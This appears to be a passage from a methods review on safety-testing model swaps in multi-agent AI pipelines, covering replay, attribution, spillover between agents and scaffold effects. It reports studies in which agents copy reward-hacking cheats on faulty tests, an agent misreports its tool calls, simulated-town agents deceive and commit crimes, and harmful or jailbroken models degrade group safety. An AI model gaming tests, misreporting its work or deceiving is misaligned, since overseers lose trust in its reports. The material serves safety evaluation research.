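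They then checked how well the two models' separate effects could predict the results of the 72 mixed pairs. Each prediction was the sum of an overall average, the typical influence of the model that wrote the early turns, and the typical response of the model that finished. These predictions explained 70% of the variance on question answering and 74% on instruction following. The remaining variance combines noise with effects specific to each pair.

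That is encouraging for a team that can't test every combination, but these benchmarks didn't measure safety. Even with a good fit across 72 pairs, one pair could still go badly wrong.

### Inherited habits

Copying a run of A partway through and letting B finish it can save money, but the result could underestimate how differently B behaves, because B would be continuing from A's record. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of change on linked tasks in shopping, travel planning and web search, and found that the new model tended to copy the reasoning and tool use in the history it inherited.

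They measured each habit with

π = (v_inherited − v_new) / (v_old − v_new)

where v_old and v_new are how often each model shows the habit with its own history, and v_inherited is how often the new model shows it with the old model's history. A value of 0 means the new model behaves as usual, and 1 means it matches the old one. In the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned budgets and verification more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. After inheriting the small model's history, it mentioned them almost as rarely as the small model did.

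Models also generally performed better with a stronger model's history and worse with a weaker one's. The pattern remained when Choi and colleagues compared only runs whose earlier sessions had the same successes and failures. They caution that the copied habits may not have caused the change in performance, because histories with the same outcomes can still differ in other ways.

Summarising the history reduced the copying but also removed useful information. When the large Qwen model took over from the small one, a summary raised its average score from 23.7 to 29.9. When the small model took over from the large one, a summary lowered its score from 28.6 to 14.7.

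Choi and colleagues measured task success, but copying could also affect safety. If B is a careless executor, it might keep checking tickets while A's careful work is in its context, then stop when it begins a new inbox. A swap test should therefore include runs that B handles from the start, and also handovers if the deployed system will use them.

### Mocked models and recorded tools

A mock is a stand-in with the same interface as a real component, but it returns answers the tester wrote in advance. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, mocked the language model for part of a test of a car-support agent. The mock's scripted answers cover greeting the driver and checking the vehicle, then the real model handles a request for winter tyres. The test checks the trace, a log of the agent's steps, and passes if the agent called the booking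 tool with the right appointment.

In the office pipeline, a mock planner could leave out the ticket check every time. If executor A still checked the ticket and executor B didn't, the tester would find the overlapping safeguards without waiting for a real planner to omit the step.

The mock shows how an executor responds to a bad plan, but not how often a real planner writes one. If B as executor grants the fake request in 40% of runs when the plan lacks the instruction, and B as planner omits the instruction half the time, the omission leads to harm in about 20% of runs. Kohl and colleagues warn that a test with every component mocked reveals little about how the components work together.

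The tools can be replaced too. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) propose mock replay, which gives a new model the tool results saved from an earlier run. A team could use it to compare models on real incidents without using live systems.

Tool results for such a replay should come from an independent log, because an agent's own account can be wrong. Vispute and Kadam describe an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its tool call named Ashburn. Their design therefore records tool calls, shell commands and file changes separately from the agent.

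Even an accurate trace doesn't establish what caused a failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined successful attacks in a large set of agent runs. Tool services had delivered 84.9% of these attacks, but 84.6% of the test tasks delivered their attacks that way. The high share could therefore come entirely from how the benchmark was built, rather than from tool services being especially dangerous.

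### Why replay fails when the environment changes

Recorded tool results are valid only while the new model takes the same actions as the old one. Suppose executor A refused the fake access request, and the tester replays that run with executor B. If B grants the request and then opens the permissions table, the recorded table won't list the attacker. B may conclude that the change failed and try again, or report that nothing happened. If B looks up the sender's address, which A never did, the recording has no result to return.

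Jarmak points out that a saved state alone isn't enough to tell which later events a change has made invalid. The log also has to link each action to the information it was based on and each result to the action that produced it. The replay can then keep the events that are still valid and rerun the rest.

Editing the messages without updating the environment can also create situations that would never occur. If planner B's bad instruction has already changed the permissions, replacing that instruction with planner A's careful one makes the conversation look safe but leaves the permissions table unsafe. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend branching before the mistake or changing the messages and the environment together.

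A better method is to save a working copy of the whole environment and run each model live from there. But a copy can be incomplete even when it appears to work perfectly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then continued from the copies using a fixed set of rules instead of a language model. Runs from copies of the same state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

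The copies had not saved the random number generator's current position, so different tool calls failed in them than in the original run. Saving that position removed every difference. The final score was the same every time, so a tester who compared only final scores would have missed the problem. Before using copies in a swap test, the tester should continue an unchanged copy and compare it with the original run. Hosted models' replies vary anyway, so with them the comparison needs repeated runs and a margin of acceptable difference set in advance.

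### Who gets the blame?

If a tester repeats a failed run once with A as planner and it ends safely, the safe ending might be chance, even if the replay is valid. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) found that regenerating a whole task confuses a real repair with ordinary variation in outcomes, and recommends keeping the history from before the change.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) accounts for chance by repeating a step many times. The software keeps the earlier actions, has the same model redo the chosen step, and runs the rest of the task from there. It can also replace a tool result, edit the history or swap the model from that step onward. Redoing an early step also redoes everything after it, so an irrelevant step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step where redoing the decision still changes the outcome.

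Testing one step at a time gives confusing results when a failure requires two mistakes. In the 18-point example, replacing A with B in both roles raises the unsafe rate by 20 points, from 5% to 25%. Putting A back as either planner or executor then lowers the rate to 6%, a fall of 19 points, so the two changes together appear to account for 38 points. But starting from (A, A), swapping B into either role raises the rate by only one point, for a total of two.

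Shah's software addresses this with the Shapley value, which averages each part's contribution over every possible order of the changes. Here the planner gets (1 + 19)/2 = 10 points, and so does the executor. In a simulated failure that required two mistakes, the software assigned the steps 0.44 and 0.45 of the blame, close to the correct equal split.

However, Shapley values hide the interaction. The planner and executor would also get 10 points each if either swap alone raised the unsafe rate from 5% to 15% and both together raised it to 25%. In that case the swaps don't interact, and testing either one alone would have revealed a problem. A team should report the unsafe rates for all four combinations alongside any split of the increase between components.

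The opposite problem occurs when either bad component alone can cause the failure. If the unsafe rate is 25% after either swap and still 25% after both, the interaction is −20 points. After both swaps, putting A back in only one role would leave the rate at 25%, so the tester could wrongly conclude that neither role matters.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a search for repairs of this kind in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*. In 24 arithmetic tasks, they corrupted messages that one or two solvers sent to a model that combined the solvers' answers. When they replayed one corrected message at a time, they found none of the repairs that needed both messages. When they also replayed selected pairs, they found the right repairs in all 24 tasks, with about half as many model calls as trying every combination.

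The method considers only pairs of messages in which neither depends on the other. This excludes a planner's instruction and the executor's response to it, so a tester of the office pipeline would have to try that pair separately. The method also requires a correct version of every message, which is easy to supply for arithmetic but harder for a plan.

### What a swap can't explain

If a tester finds that planner B makes executor A less safe, and that the whole effect comes through the first plan, the tester still doesn't know which property of planner B causes it. B may have had different safety training from planner A, or it may understand the task less well, write more confidently, or format its steps in a way that executor A misreads. Replacing planner A with planner B changes all of these at once.

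Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their comparisons. Their measure of the planner's behaviour groups together refusing requests, passing them on, splitting them into steps and adding warnings. Their test of the approval message also doesn't separate the effect of its exact wording from the effect of its apparent source's authority.

Logs of the models' actions can't fully separate such causes either. In an example from Vispute and Kadam, two agents investigating a database fault check the same network service. One is working through every layer in order, while the other is following a clue in the error message. The tool calls are identical, and an agent's explanation of its choice may be inaccurate. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several plausible explanations and no single root cause.

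More targeted experiments can narrow the possibilities. Swapping in a copy of the same model without its safety training, as in the HarmBench experiment, changes much less than swapping in another developer's model. A tester can also edit the messages, for example by changing only a message's stated source, as in tests that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe. In one experiment, models corrected the same wrong claims 23 to 93 points more often when the claims were attributed to a user, a tool or memory instead of the models' own reasoning.

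The tester could make two edited versions of planner B's saved plans, one with the missing instruction to check the ticket and one with a harmless instruction of the same length. If only the ticket instruction made executor A safer, the omission would explain A's unsafe behavior with B's plans much better than plan length would. Finding out why B omits the instruction would require experiments on B.

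## What happens when the replaced model is one of many interacting agents?

A planner affects an executor mainly through the plan it writes. In a larger group, agents can read each other's messages, build on each other's work and copy each other's habits, so replacing one agent can change how all the others behave. Statisticians call it interference when a treatment given to one member of a group affects members who didn't receive it.

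Suppose ten agents share an office inbox. All ten run on model A and log the requests they have handled in a file they can all read. They handle 5% of requests unsafely. The tester then switches one agent to model B, which handles 20% of its requests unsafely. The other nine read B's entries in the log, treat them as precedents, and begin handling 9% of their own requests unsafely.

The group's unsafe rate rises from 5% to 10.1%. B's own requests account for only 1.5 points of that rise, while the nine agents that nobody replaced account for 3.6. A tester should therefore report two outcomes separately:

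- The own effect is the change in the replaced seat, here 20 − 5 = 15 points.
- The spillover is the change among the agents that kept their model, here 9 − 5 = 4 points.

Both calculations need separate runs with ten copies of A. Comparing B with its neighbours in the same run gives only 20 − 9 = 11 points, because B has made the neighbours worse.

### How one agent's cheating spreads

The best evidence of spillover comes from an experiment that didn't swap any models. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, varied what agents could see of their teammates' work. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. They were instructed not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete. 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated when working alone.

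In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, with labels showing what the automatic check had accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison seems to come from teams whose cheats arose naturally, so the agents that saw a cheat may also have had more tempting problems. Another experiment avoided this by planting a set number of accepted cheats in the record:

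| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One accepted cheat had a very large effect on all three models. For Luna, the increase was 52 points rather than 90, because many Luna agents cheated even without an example. They likely did so because the team prompt included a sentence promising that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. A tester comparing a model alone with the same model in a team has to keep details like this the same.

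Rejecting a cheat didn't fully stop it from spreading. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left the code in the record, 34% of the agents that saw the code still cheated. A warning from an honest agent helped much more if the system hadn't already accepted the cheat. After a warning, 82% of agents still copied an accepted cheat, compared with 20% for an unlabelled one.

Because Vaid planted most of the first cheats, these figures show what happens after an agent cheats, but not how often a newly swapped-in model would start cheating. The effect of a swap depends on both. Suppose each copy of A has a 0.5% chance of starting a cheat on a task and B has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one agent starts a cheat is about 5% with ten copies of A, and about 24% with nine copies of A and one B. If every agent then copies the cheat, replacing one model makes a group-wide failure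 nearly five times as likely.

The spillover also depends on which models fill the other roles. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. But an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, readily copied another kind of cheat in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models reference code written by a small open model that had learned in training to trick automatic tests. Opus 4.7 cheated on 52% of tasks after three examples and 85% after ten, while GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%.

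Hu and colleagues also replaced the cheating model with versions that had gone through only one of its two special training stages, and copying fell almost to zero. This experiment actually swaps one model and measures the outcome only in the other agents. It shows that how one group member was trained can determine whether the rest cheat.

### Ten agents in one run are one observation

If the first cheat spreads to everyone in a group of ten copies of A, none will cheat in about 95 of 100 runs and all ten will cheat in the other five. A tester who happened to see one of those five runs might report that ten out of ten agents cheated and treat this as strong evidence, even though all ten results came from one chance event.

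Counting them separately is the same mistake as treating repeated runs of one scenario as independent, which *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls pseudoreplication.

In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026), groups of eight copies of a Qwen model discussed a budget for 30 rounds and then answered an unrelated personality questionnaire. Their answers had shifted more than those of copies that received the same briefing but never talked. Copies that wrote to themselves for the same number of steps showed about three quarters of this extra shift, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Much of the shift may therefore come from having a long history rather than from talking to others.

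The correlation between agents in the same run is a better measure of whether they depend on each other than a shift in their answers, because answers can also shift when each agent drifts separately. The highest correlation was 0.13, which means that eight agents gave about as much information as four independent ones. If cheating spread to everyone in the group, eight agents would give only as much information as one.

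A single run can't show which of these cases applies, so the safe approach is to calculate one figure per run for each outcome and base the interval on the differences between runs. This can reduce the effective sample size. Vaid's largest experiment counted 9,167 agents, but they belonged to only 12 networks, an average of three for each combination of network layout and warnings. Cheating reached 34% in one layout and 26% in the other, and Vaid acknowledges that the design had little power to compare them.

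With very few runs, even a perfect separation between two configurations' results is weak evidence of a difference. With three runs per configuration, the six runs can be divided into two labeled groups of three in 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value from shuffling the labels is 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs each, there are 70 ways, and the smallest p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

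### Replacing one agent, then two, then more

A dose design measures how the own effect and the spillover change as B takes over more of the group. For the ten office agents, it could work like this:

1. Choose the doses, such as 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 agents replaced.
2. Assign each planned group run to a dose at random.
3. Within each run, draw at random which seats B will fill.
4. For each run, calculate the unsafe rates of the B agents, the A agents and the whole group.
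5. Compare these rates across doses, with each run as one observation.

Economists use the same method, called a randomized saturation design, to study people. In *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*, Liu, Shaikh and Zhong (2026) apply it to a cash-transfer experiment in Malawi. They look for spillover by comparing schoolgirls who received no money across areas that offered it to different proportions of girls.

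Their tests assume that a member's outcome depends only on its own treatment and how many other members are treated, regardless of which ones. That is reasonable for ten office agents with identical jobs. If one agent approves the others' work, putting B in that position probably matters more than putting it in any other. Assigning B to positions at random still gives a fair average over them, but the tester should also report results for the approver's position separately.

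Low doses need more runs to measure the own effect, because with one agent replaced, each run gives nine agents' worth of data on the spillover but only one agent's worth on the own effect. At a dose of ten, no A agents remain, so there is no spillover to measure.

Testing different numbers of replaced agents is important because the effect may not grow smoothly. *Indirect tipping* (2026) reports that in groups of language-model agents, a shared convention can collapse once the minority committed to an alternative reaches a critical size. If that size were three agents out of ten, replacing one or two might do nothing, and a tester who stopped there would wrongly expect replacing a third to be harmless too.

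*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) came close to a full dose design with a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and pays 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ends below 120, everyone risks losing whatever they kept. In 1,500 games, two models shared the six seats, with the first model filling from one to five of them.

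Replacing one agent could make a group fail much more often. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in all 60 of their games, but five copies with one Qwen3-235B reached it in only 11 of 30 at the same risk levels. The Gemini players nearly always contributed exactly 2 per round, which left no surplus to cover a shortfall, and Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round. The drop was mostly due to Qwen's own behaviour. In 92% of the failed mixed games that included Qwen, changing its last-round zeros to 2 would have met the target with every other move unchanged.

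Grok 4.20 had the opposite effect. It contributed far more than its share, and most of the other models contributed less as Grok filled more seats. GPT-5.6 Luna gave about 20 units when it played with copies of itself and 10.5 when it played with five copies of Grok. Those groups usually reached the target, so a tester who looked only at the success rate would have missed Grok's effect on the other models.

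The main weakness is that each model occupied a fixed block of seats, so a model's effect could be confused with that of its position. This could matter a lot in a chat where agents speak in turn, though it may matter little in a game where everyone moves at once.

### Adding a harmful model

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Among Us*, added a deliberately harmful model to groups of five ordinary ones. They made the harmful models in four ways: with a malicious prompt, by altering the model's internal activity as it ran, by training it on bad answers, and by rewarding it for bad answers. They then tested four kinds of system:

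- Routing systems choose one model to answer each question.
- Text-based systems let models debate or comment on each other's answers.
- Prediction-level systems combine the models' predictions for each next token.
- Merging systems combine the models' internal weights into one model.

On average, the harmful model lowered scores by 7.94% on safety tests and 7.12% on reasoning tests. Scores fell most in the systems that used routers. In the worst case, the average score fell by 35% with one router and 22% with the other, compared with 5% and 7% for the two text-based systems.

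These losses mix the two outcomes in different proportions. In a router system, a harmful model can spoil only the answers to questions it receives, so the other models' answers stay the same. In a debate, the other models read the harmful answer and may change their own. Yang and colleagues report the score of the whole system, which doesn't show how often models changed their answers.

They also added a model instead of replacing one, so the harmful groups had six members and the ordinary groups had five. With one router, adding a harmful model raised the score on a safety benchmark from 0.515 to 0.777, but the extra member could have changed the score for reasons unrelated to harm. Adding a sixth ordinary model to the comparison group would have separated the effect of harmfulness from the effect of group size.

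Performance fell further when the pool contained more harmful models. With five, it fell by 88% on one safety benchmark and 59% on a set of maths problems. Like the results for the unaligned model in the HarmBench experiment, these losses are closer to a worst case than to the effect of an ordinary upgrade.

Agents in a group may not interact even if they have different roles. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) ran 576 episodes with eight assignments of models to roles, but only one agent ever acted, because a successful handover ended the task. The study therefore treats the results as evidence about the planner alone. Testers can check for this by counting the agents that acted and identifying which messages they read.

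### Emergence World

Emergence AI built a simulated town where AI agents can talk, vote, publish and earn credits, but also steal, punch and burn down buildings. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five versions of the town for up to 15 days, each with ten agents. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth had two Claude, two GPT-5-mini, three Grok and three Gemini agents. All the towns had the same roles and the same rules against crime. The crime totals come from a post on Emergence AI's website, also titled *Emergence World*.

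| Town | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

The crime totals aren't directly comparable because the agents lived for different lengths of time. Gemini's total is almost four times Grok's, but the Grok agents all died after about four days, and both towns had roughly 46 crimes a day. GPT-5-mini's agents died within a week, which also limited how many crimes they could commit. In the mixed town, crime levelled off around the time seven agents died, so this is only weak evidence that the survivors had learned restraint.

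None of these comparisons is a single swap. Going from the Claude town to the mixed one replaces eight of the ten agents with three other models at once. Each model in the mixed town also had fixed roles that encourage very different behaviour. The paper attributes 114 of the mixed town's crimes to one Gemini agent, 102 to another and 3 to the third. The model alone can't explain that spread, but different roles, a feud between two agents or chance could.

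The detailed figures come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and report that the broad pattern was consistent but the numbers varied. Without the results of every run, readers cannot tell whether the mixed town usually has 300 to 400 crimes or anywhere from 50 to 900. The post gives a total of 352 for that town, but the paper's breakdown adds up to 237. By contrast, *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) repeated its simulated online forum 30 times, which made it possible to calculate intervals.

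### Did Claude behave worse in mixed company?

Emergence AI writes that Claude agents, which were peaceful among themselves, "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed town, and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. Vaid's experiments make this plausible for some models, but the evidence from this town is weak.

The two Claude agents in the mixed town committed 3 crimes in 8,168 actions. One of them, a risk researcher prompted to take risks that others avoid, committed all three. The fairest comparison is with the risk researcher in the Claude town, who committed none. If that character were equally likely to commit crimes in either town, there would be a one in eight chance that three independent crimes all happened in the mixed town. Crimes in one run may also come from a single quarrel, which would make this even weaker evidence of a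 difference between the towns.

On deception, however, Claude agents behaved better in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' statements against the town's records and confirmed 18 cases of deception in the Claude town, mostly agents who claimed to have no credits when they had some. They confirmed 12 cases in the mixed town, none by a Claude agent, but that town had only two Claude agents, compared with ten in the Claude town, so there were fewer chances for one to lie.

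Grok's change was much larger. Crimes made up 4.6% of its actions in its own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Calmer neighbours may have restrained the Grok agents, but the comparison rests on one run of each town, and Grok played only three of the ten roles in both. Akkil and colleagues rightly present their observations as illustrations rather than causal claims about the models.

A better test would start with ten Claude agents and replace one at random with Gemini in some runs and three at random in others. It would then compare the remaining Claude agents with those in the same roles in all-Claude towns. If the Claude agents committed more crimes in the mixed towns, and more with three Gemini agents than with one, that would be good evidence that Claude learns from its neighbours.

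### Mixed groups compared with single-model groups

A model can also behave worse in a group when all its teammates are copies of itself. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either a single agent or a team of nine agents running on the same model to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. They scored each program's safety by the share of sepsis cases it caught. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs scored 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. With Opus 4.1, they scored about 5 points lower.

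They ran each condition about 30 times and counted the whole team's program as one result. Much of the gap came from agents that kept to their own part of the job and left system-wide problems to others. If a tester had compared a single Mythos agent with a mixed team, the tester could have blamed the other companies' models for a problem that occurs among copies of Mythos. A mixed group therefore needs to be compared with a single-model group of the same size.

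*MAEBE* (2025) compares six models' moral judgments when they answer alone, in groups of six copies of the same model, and in mixed groups with one agent from each model. Erisken, Gothard and colleagues asked the models to rate their agreement with moral statements, such as the claim that it is acceptable to harm some people for a greater good. The groups talked for four rounds. For each of 90 questions, the experimenters created 12 new groups of each kind and shuffled the speaking order in the mixed ones.

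The models answering alone were also told that they were part of a group, so that the prompt would not explain any difference. For most models, the answers given alone didn't reliably predict the answers of a group of six copies, and groups sometimes moved towards more extreme ratings. The average of the six models' separate answers was also a poor predictor of the mixed group's answers.

That average is a useful prediction for a swap test because it is roughly what the group would answer if the agents didn't influence each other. But Erisken and colleagues measured stated opinions, and a group that agrees more strongly with a harmful statement won't necessarily act on it. Their design also goes straight from six copies of one model to six different models, so it can't show whether one replacement would have been enough to change the group's answers.

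## Do the results hold for other scaffolds, tasks and model versions?

Most published swap experiments used one scaffold and one set of tasks, and developers have since replaced many of the models. A team can rely on such a result only to the extent that it would hold for the team's own scaffold, tasks and model versions.

*Safety Under Scaffolding*, by David Gringras, is the most detailed test of whether results hold across scaffolds. It gave six models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The scaffolds were ReAct, a critic scaffold in which a second copy of the model reviews the first answer, and map-reduce, which splits each question into parts. The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, and a sycophancy set tests whether a model agrees with whatever opinion the user has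 stated. XSTest/OR-Bench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.

On average, ReAct and the critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the study's two-point margin, while map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. The critic had larger effects on some benchmarks, but they partly cancelled out in the average, since its scores fell by 7.6 points on BBQ and rose by 4.1 on TruthfulQA.

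### When the scaffold changes the question

In map-reduce, the model first splits the question into several sub-questions. Separate worker calls each answer one sub-question without access to the rest, and a final call combines their answers. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and splitting a question usually removed its answer options. In 150 logged runs, half of the original questions had recognisable options, but only 8 of the 423 worker calls did.

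For example, a question about swallowing chewing gum might become one sub-question about digestion and another about what gum is made of. Both workers could answer correctly without addressing the misconception that the options were written to test. The final call included the full question and its options, but it also included the workers' answers to different questions. On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 64.2%.

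Gringras then put the options back into every worker's prompt for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored. GPT-5.2 gave 176, 146 and 158, and Llama 4 gave 158, 143 and 143. The missing options therefore seem to explain most of the loss for Opus but little or none of it for Llama. The new prompts also included an instruction to consider the options, which may account for some of the recovery.

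The office pipeline has no answer options to lose, so the 7.3-point drop is a poor prediction of how map-reduce would affect it. But a scaffold can lose other information that matters for safety, such as the purpose of a request. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful browser tasks to GPT-4o, which completed 10% of them when working alone. When an orchestrator divided the work between two specialists with different tools, the system completed 38%, and refusals at the planning stage fell from 75% to 40%. A likely reason is that narrow instructions such as "fill in this field" don't reveal the purpose of the whole task.

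### One swap in four scaffolds

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce raised Opus's share of sycophantic answers from 51.0% to 67.8% but lowered Llama 4's from 89.0% to 70.2%. The gap between the two models shrank from 38.0 to 2.4 points, so the effect of swapping one for the other depends heavily on the scaffold.

The next table shows how the share of sycophantic answers changes, in percentage points, when another model replaces Opus. Positive numbers mean the replacement is less safe. Each scaffold used a single model for all its calls, so each swap replaces every role at once.

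| Replacement for Opus 4.6 | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +6.5 | +5.6 | +4.7 | −13.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +14.4 | +5.8 | +13.2 | +1.8 |
| Mistral Large 2 | +16.8 | +17.2 | +18.4 | −1.2 |
| Llama 4 | +38.0 | +36.4 | +34.6 | +2.4 |

Replacing Opus with Llama appears to make the system much less safe in the first three columns and only slightly less safe in the last. The effect of replacing Opus with GPT-5.2 changes sign between direct calls and map-reduce. If the answers are independent, the 95% interval for that swap is roughly 0 to 13 points with direct calls and −20 to −8 points under map-reduce, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

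Most of the swap effects in the first three columns are similar, so a result may carry over reasonably well between scaffolds that show the model the whole question.

Opus's decline may be due to how it split the questions. Its sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions about half the time, compared with a quarter for Llama's. Opus gave sycophantic answers to 81% of the questions where its sub-questions mentioned them and 54% of the others. The two groups of questions may differ in other ways, so this doesn't establish the cause. A better test would swap only one role, with Llama writing the sub-questions and Opus doing everything else.

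Changing the instructions inside a scaffold can also change the effect of swapping models. Gringras ran 300 BBQ questions through chains of four calls that differed only in how strongly they told the model to look for bias. Replacing Opus with Mistral lowered accuracy by 5.7 points with the mildest instructions and by 27.3 points with the strongest. Mistral's losses came almost entirely from questions whose answer was in the passage. Across the six models, strong instructions made "cannot be determined" a much more common response to such questions.

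### Can one average score rank the models?

Gringras also estimated whether a model's average safety score would still be informative with other scaffolds and benchmarks. The measure is a generalizability coefficient:

G = lasting differences between models / (lasting differences + differences due to the choice of tests)

Both quantities are variances. If G is 1, the models would keep their relative positions on other tests of the same kind. If G is 0, their average scores are no help in predicting how they would compare on those tests.

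The estimate of G was 0.251. The study puts the variance of the lasting differences at about 0.00069, a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Together, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 4.5 points from the choice of benchmarks, so a three-point lead in the average score could easily disappear with different ones.

However, the 95% interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879, mainly because only five models had complete data. Leaving out the sycophancy questions raised the estimate to 0.58, while using the data from before the study's exclusions lowered it to zero. The average score could therefore be anywhere from nearly useless to quite good. This uncertainty is a strong reason not to approve a model on its average score alone, but it doesn't prove that the score is unreliable.

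It is also weak evidence about the effect of a single swap in a known pipeline. A team that wants to know whether GPT-5.2 is more sycophantic than Opus in its own map-reduce scaffold can measure that directly. The largest source of disagreement in general scores was that different models did well on different benchmarks. Gringras estimates that using 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would raise G only to about 0.51.

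### Does the model usually matter more than the scaffold?

*ShellBench* (2026) is the best evidence that many swap results should carry over between scaffolds. It ran everyday tasks on 55 combinations of 11 current models and five harnesses. The choice of model explained 75.5% of the variation in how often runs failed a safety check, and the choice of harness explained 4.7%. GPT-6 Astra failed in 9.4% of runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 24.4%, while the safest and least safe harnesses differed by 3.0 percentage points. The gap between harnesses shrank to 0.5 points among runs that left files behind, so it may come largely from how often each harness produced anything at all.

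In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the model explained 1.5% of the variance and the scaffold 0.5%. These percentages are much lower than those in *ShellBench* because they describe individual answers, which vary for many other reasons, while *ShellBench* compared averages over many runs. The ratio of the model's share to the scaffold's is a better comparison, and it was about 3 to 1 in *Safety Under Scaffolding* and about 16 to 1 in *ShellBench*.

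Even in *ShellBench*, about 20% of the variation comes from chance and from models doing unusually well or badly in particular harnesses. Attack tests suggest that such differences can be large. *HarnessRisk* (2026) found that changing the harness could change one model's attack success rate more than fourfold.

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* probably contains an example of a model swap that makes one scaffold safer and another less safe. Under an adaptive attack, GPT-5.6-Luna complied with 10% of harmful requests by itself and 28% to 66% in five scientific scaffolds. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 2% and 38% to 60%. If both ranges cover the same five scaffolds, replacing GPT-5.5 with Luna lowered the compliance rate by at least 10 points in one scaffold and raised it by at least 6 in another. Attacking the models directly would show only that Luna's rate was 8 points higher.

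Studies may disagree partly because some models' rates of unsafe behavior are already close to 0% or 100%. *ActBench* (2026) found a larger range between models than between harnesses, but it compared harnesses using a model that failed on at least 73.7% of malicious runs in every harness. That left little room for a harness to raise the rate. Feng and colleagues found that the harness mattered more for stronger models, because weak models often caused harm in every harness. Hagag and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of harmful browser tasks in any arrangement of agents, so the arrangement hardly mattered.

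A model that is much safer than another when working alone can be only slightly safer in a pipeline with several agents. In Hagag and colleagues' browser tests, replacing Llama-70B with Qwen3-VL cut harmful completions from 27% to 9% when one agent worked alone, but only from 42% to 40% when there were two specialist agents.

*OpenSkillRisk* (2026), which tests agents on risky third-party add-ons, suggests another reason results transfer unevenly. The model mainly affected whether an agent recognised a risk, while the harness determined whether the agent could explicitly stop the risky work. The effect of a model swap on risk recognition may therefore carry over to other harnesses better than its effect on the final harm.

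### The same pipelines on other tasks

Liu and colleagues repeated their planner-executor experiment on 84 scenarios adapted from four other agent-safety benchmarks. The next table shows, in percentage points, the effect of rewording alone and the total effect, which also includes the planner and its approval message.

| Executor | Rewording, original 30 | Rewording, other 84 | Total, original 30 | Total, other 84 |
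|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +21 | +11 | 0 | +2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +14 | +13 | +30 | +10 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | +14 | +23 | +21 | −6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +8 | −3 | −9 | −4 |

Rewording raised compliance for the same three executors on both sets of scenarios. The total effects changed much more, with DeepSeek's going from a 21-point rise in compliance to a 6-point fall. Based on the published p-values, this change is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. With the rewording effect subtracted, the planner and the approval message together added about 7 points to DeepSeek's compliance on the original scenarios and removed about 29 on the others.

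One plausible explanation is that the planner refused more of the new requests. Rewording affects only the request and the executor, while the total also depends on which requests the planner lets through. But Liu and colleagues wrote the reworded version of every scenario themselves, so even the rewording result hasn't been tested fully independently.

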